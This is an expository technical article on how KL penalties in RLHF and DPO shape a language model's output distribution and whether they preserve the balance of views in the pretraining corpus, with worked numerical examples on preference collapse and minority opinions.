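# KL Penalties in Language Model Training and the Values of the Pretraining Corpus

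## The base model, the reference model and the KL penalty

A KL penalty is a term in a language model's training objective that lowers the model's score as its outputs drift away from those of a frozen reference model, usually an earlier copy of itself. "KL" stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. Developers use the penalty mainly in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which turns a program that continues text into an assistant whose answers people prefer. The reference model descends from a network that learned to predict an enormous body of text by millions of authors, who disagree about morals, politics and many other subjects. The penalty may therefore also discourage the model from moving away from the mixture of opinions and habits in that text. Whether it does, and how strongly, depends on details of training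 that people often conflate.

### What pretraining fits

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities the model assigns to each of its tokens in turn. Pretraining, the first stage of training, adjusts the model to lower its average loss over a large corpus. The loss on each token is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave that token. The resulting model, before any further training, is the base model.

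Suppose that after certain opening words, 90 per cent of the documents in the corpus go on to call eating meat acceptable and 10 per cent call it wrong. If the model gives the second continuation probability q, its average loss at that point is −0.9·log(1 − q) − 0.1·log q. With natural logarithms, this is 0.69 at q = 0.5 and 0.47 at q = 0.01. The minimum, 0.33, is at q = 0.1, and a model that gave the minority continuation zero probability would have an infinite loss. So the best predictor reproduces the proportions in the corpus and gives a view no extra probability for being popular or better argued.

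People who train assistants have long treated this as a defect. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, complain that training on likelihood pushes a model to put probability on every human example, including the bad ones. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, write that a model should know about a misconception that half of all people believe, for example, but that nobody wants the model to assert it in half of its answers.

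The pretraining aggregate is the mixture of all authors' text, as approximated by the base model's probabilities. Unlike an opinion poll, it weights views by how much text expresses them, so someone who posts a thousand times counts a thousand times. The mixture also changes with the context. A prompt that reads like a vegan cookbook will produce a different mix of views on meat than one that reads like a barbecue forum, so the base model has no single view of meat.

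### KL divergence and its two directions

In the example above, the loss at q = 0.01 exceeded the minimum by 0.14. That excess is a KL divergence. For two distributions P and Q over the same set of responses,

KL(P || Q) = Σ P(y) · log( P(y) / Q(y) ),

which is the average, over samples from P, of the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. The divergence is zero when P and Q are identical and positive otherwise. As Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook, points out, people call it a distance only loosely, because it lacks the formal properties of one. The most obvious failure is that swapping P and Q changes the answer.

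Take a reference model that gives the two views of meat probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and a trained model that gives 0.5 to each. With the trained model first, the divergence is

0.5·log(0.5/0.9) + 0.5·log(0.5/0.1) = −0.294 + 0.805 = 0.511 nats.

With the reference first, it is

0.9·log(0.9/0.5) + 0.1·log(0.1/0.5) = 0.529 − 0.161 = 0.368 nats.

The gap is modest here but enormous at the extremes. If the trained model stops giving the 10 per cent view entirely, the divergence is log(1/0.9), or about 0.105 nats, with the trained model first, and infinite with the reference first. If the trained model gives only the 10 per cent view, the divergence with the trained model first is log 10, or about 2.3 nats. The divergence in that order would be infinite only if the trained model produced something outside the reference model's support, the set of responses to which the reference gives more than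 zero probability.

Pretraining minimises KL(data || model), the divergence with the data as the first argument, which most authors call forward KL. The average loss equals this divergence plus the entropy of the data, which does not depend on the model. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) describes standard supervised training in the same terms. Because the average runs over the data, the loss heavily penalises a model for missing anything the data contain, and the resulting behaviour is usually called "mass-covering".

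The KL penalty in RLHF takes the trained model as its first argument, so it averages over the trained model's own samples. Responses that the model has stopped giving contribute almost nothing, however common they were in the reference model. This is reverse KL, which is usually described as "mode-seeking". However, *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) calls the divergence with the trained model first "forward KL", so the order of the arguments is a safer guide than the label.

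### From base model to penalised training

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) described the best-known version of the pipeline in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. Their team at OpenAI turned the base model GPT-3 into assistant models called InstructGPT.

The first step after pretraining was supervised fine-tuning (SFT). About 40 contractors wrote examples of good responses, and the team trained GPT-3 to give those responses higher probability, using about 13,000 prompts. SFT uses the same kind of loss as pretraining, but on a much smaller, carefully chosen corpus.

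The team then trained the reward model, a separate network that takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number. Contractors ranked four to nine responses to each prompt, and the team fitted the network so that differences in its scores predict those rankings. Under the standard assumption, the Bradley–Terry model, the probability that a person prefers response A to response B is 1 / (1 + exp(r(B) − r(A))), where r is the score. If A scores one point higher than B, this probability is about 73 per cent.

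In the last step the SFT model generated responses to new prompts, the reward model scored them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm called PPO shifted probability towards the responses that scored well. This is on-policy training, meaning that the responses come from the very model in training. Written out, the aim is to maximise

E[ r(x, y) ] − β · KL( π || π_ref ).

Here x is a prompt, y is a response drawn from the model in training, π is that model's distribution over responses, and π_ref is the frozen reference model's distribution. Both terms are averages over prompts. The coefficient β, which Lambert writes as λ, weights the KL penalty, so a larger β keeps the model closer to the reference. Some papers put the coefficient on the reward instead, so a larger value lets the model move further from the reference. Values from different papers can therefore be compared only after checking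 which term the coefficient multiplies.

The penalty is simple to implement. The trained model generates a response, both it and the reference model compute the response's probability, and the program subtracts β·log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) from the reward. With β at 0.1, a response twenty times as likely under the trained model as under the reference loses 0.3 points. A response that is less likely under the trained model than under the reference gains points, but the expected penalty is never negative.

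Korbak and colleagues argue that without the penalty, the model that maximises expected reward puts all its probability on the single highest-scoring response, or splits it among the responses that tie for the highest score. A better reward model would not fix this, because it happens even when the reward captures human preferences perfectly. Real reward models have also learned from a limited range of outputs, and their scores mean little far outside that range. Stiennon and colleagues justify the penalty on both grounds, as a way to keep outputs varied and close to those the reward model has seen. Neither reason concerns preserving anyone's values, so if the penalty does preserve them, it does so as a side effect.

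Rafailov and colleagues introduced direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains directly on pairs of preferred and rejected responses, without a separate reward model or a reinforcement learning loop. Its loss contains the same β and the same reference model.

### Which model serves as the reference

The KL penalty usually keeps the model being trained close to the SFT model rather than to the pretraining corpus. Stiennon and colleagues, and later Ouyang and colleagues, measured the divergence from their SFT models. Rafailov and colleagues use the SFT model when one is available and otherwise make a substitute by training on the preferred responses. Lambert describes the instruction-tuned model as the most common choice and mentions earlier reinforcement learning checkpoints as an alternative.

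The link to the corpus is therefore indirect, and it is weakest at SFT. SFT normally carries no KL penalty, so nothing in its loss measures how far the model has moved from the base model. Ouyang and colleagues made sixteen passes over their demonstrations, even though the loss on held-out examples began to worsen after one, because the extra passes improved both reward scores and human ratings. If demonstrations change how a model talks about meat, the later penalty keeps it close to the changed version. On subjects the demonstrations never touch, the SFT model may still answer much as the base model would, and there the penalty could preserve the corpus's influence more or less intact, though experiments would have to show how much survives.

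InstructGPT also had a more direct tie to the corpus. During reinforcement learning, the team mixed in updates that raised the probability of ordinary pretraining text, because performance on some public language benchmarks had dropped. These updates added a forward-KL pull towards the corpus itself, alongside the reverse-KL pull towards the SFT model. In the paper, "InstructGPT" refers by default to models trained with both, so evidence about such a model's leanings cannot isolate the effect of the KL penalty without a further comparison.

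Lambert reviews experiments in which on-policy training left models closer to their starting point than SFT did, even without a KL penalty in the objective. So a finished model's resemblance to its base model is, by itself, poor evidence that a penalty kept it close.

### Where the penalty came from

The KL penalty predates chat assistants. In *Sequence Tutor*, Jaques, Gu and colleagues (2016) borrowed it from KL control, a branch of control theory in which an agent receives reward but is penalised for departing from some prior behaviour. They worked with small recurrent networks that generated melodies and molecules. After training a network on data, they kept a frozen copy as the prior and trained another copy with reinforcement learning, for example to follow some rules of music theory. They divided the reward by a constant c, whereas later authors multiply the penalty by β. The two methods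 have the same optimum when c equals β.

Their reasons differ from the ones that became standard. They wanted to keep what the network had learned from data because the rules of music theory don't fully describe a good melody. They also observed that biased data alone can be a poor guide, and cited text as the example. They had thus already raised both sides of the present question, since the prior carries information worth keeping along with the faults of its source.

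Jaques, Ghandeharioun and colleagues then applied KL control to language in *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog* (July 2019). They trained recurrent dialogue models with rewards computed from cues such as the sentiment of a user's replies. Two months later, in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues combined the parts that RLHF still uses: a large pretrained transformer (a version of GPT-2 with 774 million parameters), a reward model trained on human comparisons, and the KL penalty. Their paper is often called the first RLHF paper on language models, which is fair if "RLHF" means that combination.

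Ziegler and colleagues also used the penalty to help define the task. In their style tasks, people judged only whether a continuation was cheerful or vividly descriptive, and the researchers relied on the reference model to keep the text coherent and on topic.

"Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences" used different reference models for different tasks. For the style tasks, the reference was GPT-2 after further training on a collection of books. For most of the summarisation runs, it was the pretrained model with a lowered sampling temperature, which sharpens the probabilities. At the temperature used for news articles, a two-way choice between tokens at 90 and 10 per cent becomes roughly 99 to 1. Even a reference with no fine-tuning can therefore under-represent the rarer choices in its corpus.

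They also noticed that runs with the same β but different random seeds could end with quite different divergences. In some experiments they varied β, raising it by up to 2 per cent per update whenever the measured divergence exceeded a target and lowering it whenever the divergence fell short. The targets were 6 nats for descriptive text and 10 nats for cheerful text, over continuations of 24 tokens. A model can move far from the reference despite a KL penalty if doing so earns enough reward. At 10 nats, the trained model's own continuations were, on a geometric average, some 22,000 times as probable under the trained model as under the reference.

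In 2022, InstructGPT applied the KL penalty to a general-purpose assistant, with an SFT model as the reference. Lambert recounts in *Lecture 10* that the penalty has since become less common, particularly in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), where a program checks the answer and no reward model is needed.

The useful unit for studying values is a disposition, meaning a tendency to give one kind of response. It can be treated as the total probability of all responses of that kind to a given prompt. A disposition's probability under the reference model is its base rate. What does the penalty preserve of these base rates when training also optimizes a reward? And if a value was rare among the people who wrote the corpus, and is still rare in the reference model, can training make it common?

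## What the penalised objective preserves

For any bounded reward and any β above zero, the penalised objective has exactly one best solution. On a prompt x, it gives each response y the probability

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp( r(x, y)/β ) / Z(x).

The KL-regularised optimum multiplies the reference model's probability for each response by a factor that grows exponentially with the reward, then divides by Z(x) so that the probabilities add up to one. Z(x) is the sum of π_ref(y|x)·exp(r(x, y)/β) over all possible responses. In theory, this distribution determines what happens to base rates when training also raises a reward.

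### Deriving the optimum

A short proof appears in an appendix by Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*. Fix one prompt and leave x out of the notation. The objective is

J(π) = Σ π(y)·r(y) − β · Σ π(y)·log( π(y)/π_ref(y) ).

Divide by β and gather everything under one sum:

J(π)/β = Σ π(y) · [ r(y)/β − log( π(y)/π_ref(y) ) ].

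Since r(y)/β is the logarithm of exp(r(y)/β), the bracket collapses into a single logarithm:

J(π)/β = Σ π(y) · log( π_ref(y)·exp(r(y)/β) / π(y) ).

The numerator equals Z·π*(y), by the definition of π*. The probabilities π(y) sum to one, so log Z comes out of the sum, and what remains is a KL divergence:

J(π)/β = log Z − KL( π || π* ).

Only the last term depends on π. The divergence reaches its minimum, zero, only when π = π*, so only π* maximises J. Any other model π scores β·KL(π || π*) below the maximum.

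*Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (Fan, 2026) derives the same formula with a Lagrange multiplier. An intermediate step shows that, at the optimum, the penalised reward r(y) − β·log(π*(y)/π_ref(y)) is the same for every response. If it were higher for one response than another, moving a little probability from the lower to the higher would increase the objective.

Fan also lists the conditions, which are that the rewards have an upper bound and that the reference gives some probability to everything the trained model produces. The formula multiplies the reference probability, so a response whose probability starts at zero stays at zero whatever its reward.

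In the earlier example, 90 per cent of the reference model's responses call eating meat acceptable and 10 per cent call it wrong. If the reward model scores the second view one point higher, then at β = 1 the odds of that view are multiplied by e, about 2.7, and its share rises to 23 per cent. At β = 0.5 its share rises to 45 per cent, and at β = 0.1 to more than 99.9 per cent. Only the ratio of reward to β matters, so doubling both does not change the optimum. Adding a constant to every reward on a prompt has no effect either, as Rafailov and colleagues note, because it multiplies Z and the weight of every response by the same factor.

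### The reference model as a prior

The formula has the same form as Bayes' rule, in which the posterior is proportional to the prior times the likelihood of the evidence. Korbak and colleagues interpret the reference model as the prior, exp(r/β) as the likelihood, and the optimum as the posterior.

Their appendix gives a case in which this is literally true. The reward r is the logarithm of the probability that a text is inoffensive, and β is 1. Then exp(r) is that probability, and the optimum is the reference model's distribution conditioned on the text being inoffensive. Other values of β change how much the evidence counts. Since exp(r/β) is exp(r) raised to the power 1/β, the evidence counts twice when β is 0.5 and ten times when β is 0.1. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) describes the update with no penalty as infinite.

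Korbak and colleagues also describe a chatbot that must never swear but may otherwise behave normally. The target distribution gives zero probability to every response that contains a curse and rescales the rest. If a fifth of the reference model's responses contained curses, each clean response would become 1.25 times as probable, and the relative probabilities of clean responses would stay the same.

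Bayes' rule describes this arithmetic but doesn't justify the prior. A prior normally expresses how likely something is to be true, whereas a reference model's 9 to 1 odds on eating meat reflect how often people wrote one view rather than the other, perhaps after some fine-tuning. Someone who thinks that eating meat is wrong has no reason to accept those odds as evidence against their view. The Bayesian reading is more persuasive for grammar and coherence, where frequency in the corpus is a fair guide to what people want from a model.

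Developers can also change the prior. *Aligning language models with human preferences* (Korbak, 2024) reports that using human preferences from the start of pretraining tends to work better than introducing them only at fine-tuning.

### Equal reward keeps the reference odds

For two responses to the same prompt, dividing one probability by the other removes Z:

π*(y1)/π*(y2) = [ π_ref(y1)/π_ref(y2) ] · exp( (r(y1) − r(y2))/β ).

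If the two rewards are equal, the exponential is 1 and the odds are exactly those of the reference model. This holds for every β above zero, so a weak penalty preserves these odds exactly as well as a strong one. In this precise sense, the penalty preserves the reference model's odds, along with whatever the corpus contributed to them, wherever the raters are indifferent. Without the penalty, the objective would not determine the proportions among tied responses.

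Under the Bradley–Terry model, the gap between two rewards is the logarithm of the odds that a rater prefers one response to the other. The gap is therefore zero when half the raters strongly prefer one view and half strongly prefer the other, just as it is when all the raters are indifferent. *Simultaneous Reward Distillation and Preference Learning* (2024) derives this zero gap for what it calls non-deterministic preferences. So if a moral question splits the raters evenly and the reference model favours one answer 9 to 1, the optimum of the penalised objective also favours it 9 to 1. This preserves the majority view in the pretraining text, even though the raters had no majority.

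Such splits are probably common. Korbak and colleagues cite earlier work in which pairs of annotators agreed 68 per cent of the time in Stiennon and colleagues' summarisation study and 72 per cent of the time for InstructGPT.

When the raters lean one way, their odds multiply the reference odds after being raised to the power 1/β:

final odds = reference odds × (rater odds)^(1/β).

Suppose the reference model gives the response that calls eating meat wrong 10 per cent of the time, odds of 1 to 9, and 60 per cent of raters prefer it, odds of 1.5 to 1. At β = 1, training multiplies the reference odds by 1.5. At β = 0.1, it multiplies them by 1.5 to the tenth power, about 58, which raises the response's probability from 10 per cent to above 85 per cent. As β shrinks further, that probability approaches 100 per cent. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026) discusses this outcome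 under the name "preference collapse".

The result is about single responses and does not apply directly to dispositions. A disposition's final probability is its base rate multiplied by the average of exp(r/β) over its responses, then divided by Z. An average of exponentials exceeds the exponential of the average whenever the rewards vary. Suppose every response defending meat-eating scores 0, while half the responses against it score 0.5 and half score −0.5, so that both views have the same average reward. At β = 0.2, the base rate of the view against meat-eating is multiplied by about 6.1 before dividing by Z, and its probability rises from 10 to 41 per cent, because its best responses gain far more than its worst ones lose. At β = 1 it reaches only 11 per cent. Raters who are neutral between two views on average can therefore still shift the balance if one side's arguments vary more in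 quality.

### A reference that mixes many authors

Rafailov and colleagues remark that the people who wrote the training data had a wide variety of goals, priorities and skills. Suppose the reference model reproduces that variety as a mixture:

π_ref(y) = Σ w_a · p_a(y).

Here p_a is the distribution of responses that group a would write, and w_a is the group's share, which depends on the prompt. Fan's account of prediction from context uses the standard rule of multiplying a group's initial weight by the probability that the group would have produced the context so far.

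To find the optimum, multiply every term of the mixture by exp(r(y)/β). For each group, let G_a be the average of exp(r/β) over the responses that group would write, that is, E_{p_a}[exp(r/β)]. Then p_a(y)·exp(r(y)/β) equals G_a·p_a*(y), where p_a* is the optimum that would result if group a had written the whole reference. Put this back into the sum and rescale:

π*(y) = Σ w_a* · p_a*(y), with w_a* = w_a·G_a / Σ_b w_b·G_b.

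The optimum is still a mixture of the same groups. Each group's distribution shifts towards its higher-scoring responses, and groups whose responses score higher gain weight in the mixture while the others lose it.

In a simple example, the reference model assigns 90, 9 and 1 per cent of its probability to three groups of responses, A, B and C. Each response in C earns one unit of reward more than any response in A or B, and rewards are otherwise equal. The optimum divides the probability as follows.

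| β | Group A | Group B | Group C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 90% | 9% | 1% |
| 1 | 88.5% | 8.8% | 2.7% |
| 0.5 | 84.6% | 8.5% | 6.9% |
| 0.2 | 36.4% | 3.6% | 60.0% |
| 0.1 | 0.41% | 0.04% | 99.55% |

Because β is inside an exponent, a fivefold change in β takes group C from a small minority of responses to almost all of them. Saying that a developer "used a KL penalty" is therefore uninformative without the size of the rewards relative to β. The ratio of group A to group B stays at 10 to 1 in every row, so if the two groups differ on something the raters never considered, training preserves the reference model's balance between them. Both groups may still become rare. At β = 0.1, group B supplies about one response in 2,500.

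An unrewarded trait can still spread if it tends to occur with a rewarded one. Suppose 80 per cent of group C's responses are in a solemn, sermon-like style, against 10 per cent in the other groups, and the raters don't care about style. Solemn responses begin at just under 11 per cent of the total and reach 52 per cent at β = 0.2. The ratio of solemn to plain responses is unchanged within each group, as the equal-reward result implies, but the groups have changed size. The penalty preserves the make-up of each set of equally rewarded responses, but a trait's overall frequency may change substantially.

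The derivation doesn't require the network to contain anything resembling separate authors. If we divided the same text by country, decade or website instead, the optimum would be the same distribution, described differently.

### How DPO builds in the reference

Direct preference optimisation starts from the same optimum and runs the formula backwards. Rafailov and colleagues take logarithms and solve for the reward:

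r(x, y) = β·log( π*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) ) + β·log Z(x).

Z(x) is a sum over every possible response, so nobody can compute it for a language model. But Bradley–Terry needs only the difference between two rewards on the same prompt, and β·log Z(x) appears in both and cancels. Write y_w for the preferred response, y_l for the rejected one, and σ(z) for 1/(1 + exp(−z)). The probability that a rater prefers y_w becomes

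σ( β·[ log( π*(y_w|x)/π*(y_l|x) ) − log( π_ref(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_l|x) ) ] ).

DPO replaces π* with the model being trained and adjusts that model to maximise the probability of the recorded preferences. The loss on each pair is the negative logarithm of the expression above.

The reference model enters only through the second term in the square brackets, which is its own log-odds for the pair. When training starts, the model and the reference are identical, so the bracket is zero and the loss is log 2 on every pair, however rare the preferred response was. Suppose 73 per cent of raters prefer y_w, which corresponds to one unit of reward, and β is 0.2. The loss is then lowest when the bracket equals 5, where the odds of y_w have grown by a factor of 148. A preferred response that began at 1 to 9 ends at about 16 to 1, and one that began at 9 to 1 ends above 1,300 to 1, the same odds the optimum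 gives.

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues prove that DPO and RLHF share an optimum even when real preferences don't follow the Bradley–Terry model, as long as some set of finite rewards fits the comparisons best.

### When the DPO anchor disappears

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues' main objection to DPO is that the condition of finite rewards can fail. Suppose every rater prefers y to y′. The Bradley–Terry model gives this preference a probability of 1 only if the reward gap is infinite. Dividing the gap by β leaves it infinite, so the optimal policy gives y′ zero probability however large β is. β also restrains the model less as the raters approach unanimity.

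The labels for a pair of responses are unanimous much more often than people are. If 80 per cent of raters prefer y and three raters picked at random compare the pair, all three will choose y about half the time. With only one label per pair, the labels are always unanimous. DPO's loss on a pair with unanimous labels has no minimum, because it keeps falling, ever more slowly, as the gap between the two responses' implicit rewards grows.

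Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues demonstrated the effect with three responses, a, b and c, and a dataset of three comparisons in which a beat b, b beat c and a beat c. Over 18,000 training steps and ten random seeds, DPO moved all the probability to a at every value of β they tried. They also argue that DPO removes a response that never wins a comparison, whatever the value of β. They consider this case much more common in real data, where most possible responses appear rarely or never. An unusual view that appears in two comparisons and loses both could therefore vanish, even if a fifth of raters would have chosen it.

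In theory, RLHF has the same weakness, because a reward model that fitted unanimous labels perfectly would also need infinite reward gaps. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues argue that RLHF avoids this in practice because developers regularise the reward model, so it underfits and the gaps stay finite. DPO has no separate reward model to underfit, though stopping training early can limit the problem.

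Their remedy, identity preference optimisation (IPO), replaces the Bradley–Terry score with the probability that a response beats one drawn at random from the comparison set. This reward lies between 0 and 1, so training can change the odds between two responses by at most a factor of exp(1/β). If two responses appear equally often in the comparisons and one always beats the other, the winner scores 3/4 and the loser 1/4, counting each response's tie with itself as half a win. The gap is therefore 0.5. If the reference model gives the two equal probability, IPO raises the winner to 62 per cent at β = 1 and to 99.3 per cent at β = 0.1, while DPO would raise it to 100 per cent in both cases. If the winner began at 10 per cent, IPO at β = 1 would raise it only to 15 per cent.

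IPO trains on pairs with a squared error that pushes the bracketed difference in the DPO formula towards 1/(2β), penalising the model for overshooting as well as for falling short. In the three-response test, IPO stayed close to the reference when β was large. The mathematical case against DPO is convincing, but these tests involved three or four abstract options and no language model, and Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues leave experiments on real preference data to future work.

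IPO also leaves part of the problem unsolved. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) points out that both losses keep the ratio between two responses' probabilities near the reference ratio, but don't keep either probability near its reference value. In an example from Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues, the reference model gives three responses a probability of 1/3 each, and the comparisons cover only two of them. Any model with the right ratio between those two minimises the loss, whether it gives the third a probability of 1/3, zero or 99 per cent. *Simultaneous Reward Distillation and Preference Learning* warns that the DPO loss can in theory favour tokens that never appeared in the training data.

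RLHF with an explicit penalty is safer here. If a response that was never compared started to become more likely, it would appear in the model's own samples and lower the reward.

How often each pair of responses is compared can also affect the result. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) gives an example with three responses whose true rewards are 1, 2 and 0. With ten comparisons of each pair, DPO gave the best response the highest probability, 48 per cent. When the first and third responses were compared fifty times and the other pairs only five times each, DPO gave the best response the lowest probability, 21 per cent, and IPO also ranked it last. A model that could set each response's probability freely would recover the true order from either dataset, provided the labels matched the Bradley–Terry proportions exactly. Real networks cannot adjust each response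 independently, so the result can depend on which views are compared and how often, as well as on the raters and the reference model.

### From the formula to a trained model

The closed form describes a target that training may not reach. Korbak and colleagues separate choosing the target from trying to reach it, and they note that the network may be unable to represent the target. Fan adds that PPO and related algorithms optimise substitutes for the penalised objective. *Conditioning Predictive Models* treats whether the Bayesian result holds in practice as an open question.

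An experiment by Rafailov and colleagues suggests that the gap exists. They took a GPT-2-large model fine-tuned on film reviews and trained it to write positive ones, with a sentiment classifier as the true reward. Across 22 runs of several methods, they measured reward and divergence from the reference model every 100 steps. DPO achieved higher reward than PPO at every divergence, even when they trained PPO on the classifier's own scores. No model can achieve higher reward than the exact optimum at the same divergence, so the PPO runs must have fallen short of it.

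Training may miss the optimum most easily on the odds between equally rewarded outputs, which the equal-reward result preserves. A model that departs from the optimum loses β·KL(π || π*). In the three-group example, the optimum keeps groups A and B at exactly 10 to 1, but a model that dropped B entirely and rescaled the other groups would lose only about 0.04 units of reward at β = 0.5. At β = 0.1 it would lose about 0.00004, which is far too small to detect in a noisy training run.

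The derivation also treats each prompt separately, and the objective does not constrain the model's answers to prompts outside the training set. A network uses the same weights for all prompts, so training on questions about cooking may change its answers about animal rights in ways that no formula for a single prompt can predict.

Finally, the penalised objective preserves the reference model's odds, not the corpus's. If supervised fine-tuning has already moved the balance on meat from 9:1 to 99:1, the penalty preserves 99:1, even if the objective is perfectly optimised.

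## What theory says about minority preferences

The penalised objective keeps the reference model's odds when the raters are evenly split. If the raters favour one view, the odds depend on both their preference and the reference model's, so a view that is unpopular with the raters and already rare in the reference model becomes even rarer.

Studies have found language models putting more than 99 per cent of their probability on the dominant opinion, and researchers often blamed faulty reward models. In *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) argue that the bias is in the method itself and that a perfect reward model would not remove it.

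### A product of two sets of odds

Their standard is preference matching, which a model meets if each response's probability is proportional to exp(r). If there are two responses and 30 per cent of raters prefer the first, a model that meets the standard gives the first 30 per cent of the time.

Suppose 30 per cent of raters prefer the response that calls eating meat wrong, and the reference model gives that response 10 per cent of the time. At β = 1, the KL-regularised optimum multiplies the two sets of odds:

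(30/70) × (10/90) = 0.048,

which is a share of about 4.5 per cent. The view ends up rarer than it was among the raters and rarer than it was in the reference model.

If a response starts with a 10 per cent share and only a minority of raters prefer it, its final share is below 10 per cent at every β. Changing β only changes the power, 1/β, to which the raters' odds are raised, and odds below one stay below one at any positive power. The table gives the final share of a response that starts at 10 per cent, for three levels of support among the raters.

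| | 30% of raters prefer it | 50% prefer it | 70% prefer it |
|---|---|---|---|
| β = 1 | 4.5% | 10% | 20.6% |
| β = 0.5 | 2.0% | 10% | 37.7% |
| β = 0.1 | 0.0023% | 10% | 99.8% |
| No penalty | 0% | undetermined | 100% |
| Preference matching | 30% | 50% | 70% |

In the last column, a β of about 0.28 would happen to produce 70 per cent. A question with a different split or starting point would need a different β, but training normally uses one value for all prompts. Xiao and colleagues also show that replacing the KL divergence with another f-divergence still leaves the reference model's probability as a factor in the formula.

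### Collapse with and without the penalty

Raheja and Pochhi attribute preference collapse to the absence of a KL penalty, but they cite Xiao and colleagues, who attribute it to the penalty. The table includes both outcomes. Xiao and colleagues also point out that without a penalty, even a 51 to 49 split among raters makes the model always give the majority's answer. The reference model does not affect that result.

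With a penalty, the danger comes from a lopsided reference model. If the reference model gives a view 1 per cent of the time and 90 per cent of raters prefer it, the optimum at β = 1 still gives it only 8 per cent of the time. Xiao and colleagues mainly use the term "preference collapse" for this collapse onto the reference model's favourite, but the term also covers collapse onto the raters' favourite. Where the two favourites are the same, as in the table's first column, the minority view loses whatever β a developer chooses.

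*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that, with KL regularisation, every response with a non-zero probability under the reference keeps a non-zero probability. The paper's claim that KL regularisation "prevents mode collapse" appears to contradict the results above, but the proof allows probabilities as small as the 0.0023 per cent in the table, or one response in 43,000.

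### What happens when the reference is neutral

Xiao and colleagues then ask which penalty would produce preference matching. Let R(π) be a term added to the reward of a response with probability π. At the optimum, r + R(π) + π·R′(π) must be the same for every response. Matching requires r to equal log π plus a constant. Substituting one into the other gives

R(π) + π·R′(π) = −log π + constant.

The left side is the derivative of π·R(π), so integrating gives R(π) = −log π, apart from terms that don't affect the optimum. The average of −log π over a model's responses is the model's entropy, which measures how spread out the responses are. The method therefore maximises reward plus entropy, with no coefficient to tune.

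This is the ordinary KL penalty with β = 1 and a reference model that gives every possible response the same probability. It removes the corpus's influence on grammar as well as on opinions. Almost all strings of tokens are gibberish, and a uniform reference gives them the same probability as sensible ones. When Xiao and colleagues tried the recipe on OPT-1.3B, a small open model, its perplexity (roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between at each step) was above 2,300, against about 7 for standard RLHF. One output from the larger Llama-2-7B, after a question about bird migration, ended with the word "thank" repeated over and over.

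They therefore brought the reference model back as a filter. Responses whose reference probability exceeds a threshold α get the entropy term, and the rest get the usual KL penalty. The matching guarantee then holds only among the responses that pass the filter.

To test this version, they sampled pairs of responses and measured the KL divergence between the trained model's relative probabilities and the reward model's preferences. On Llama-2-7B at β = 1, the divergence was 1.57 with α = 0.3, compared with 2.23 for standard RLHF. The text became somewhat less fluent, with perplexity rising from 4.82 to 5.64. Average response length also grew from 108 to 254 tokens, and measured entropy fell even though the method rewards entropy.

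Response length complicates the test. For most pairs, the reference model gave one response nearly all of the relative probability, while the reward model's preferences were much more even. Xiao and colleagues suspect that much of the reference model's apparent prejudice reflects length. Each extra token lowers a response's probability. At an average probability of 0.8 per token, a response that is 20 tokens longer than another is about 87 times less probable, whichever view it expresses.

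Comparing two sampled sentences therefore doesn't estimate a disposition's total probability, and the improvement from 2.23 to 1.57 is weak evidence about opinions. Some of the improvement may come from the new method making nearly all responses about equally long. The argument about odds doesn't depend on this experiment, since it also applies to two groups of responses if rewards are equal within each group.

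### Why a small β still concentrates the output

A developer who distrusts the reference model might choose a small β so that the raters' preferences dominate. But in the table, small values of β turn a 70 per cent majority into near-unanimity. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) argue in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* that optimising the objective produces this kind of narrowing, which they call mode collapse, so a training run that narrows a model's output may be working correctly.

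One of the two common settings they single out is equal rewards, where the optimum keeps the reference odds. If those odds are 99 to 1, one answer dominates whatever the value of β.

When the KL penalty is weak, one of two competing responses nearly always wins outright. At the optimum, a response that starts at 10 per cent ends up as likely as its 90 per cent rival only if its reward is higher by exactly β·log 9. That gap is 0.22 at β = 0.1 and 0.022 at β = 0.01. At β = 0.01, an error of 0.05 in the reward gap multiplies the final odds by 148, and a reward model fitted to noisy human comparisons is unlikely to be precise enough to avoid such errors.

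Huang, Xu and Li (2026), in *All Work and No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy*, prove a general version for strategies in mathematical reasoning. For any fixed β, a large enough reward gap puts nearly all the probability on one strategy. Under the closed form, a group that starts at 1 per cent reaches 99 per cent once its reward lead over everything else is 9.2 times β.

Reversing the direction of the KL penalty, so that the reference comes first, changes less than one might hope. *The Choice of Divergence* (2025) reports that models trained on verifiable tasks with the usual reverse-KL penalty settled on one style of solution, while a forward-KL penalty produced several. GX-Chen and colleagues, however, find that either direction fails when used naively. The mathematics leaves room for both findings. With a forward-KL penalty, the optimum gives each response the probability

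π(y) = β·π_ref(y) / (c − r(y)),

where c makes the probabilities sum to one. Equally rewarded responses keep their reference odds here too, but a lower-scoring group shrinks roughly in proportion to β instead of exponentially. Take again the three groups that start at 90, 9 and 1 per cent, with the last scoring one unit higher than the others. At β = 0.1, the middle group keeps 0.9 per cent under forward KL and 0.04 per cent under reverse KL. The winner takes at least 90 per cent either way.

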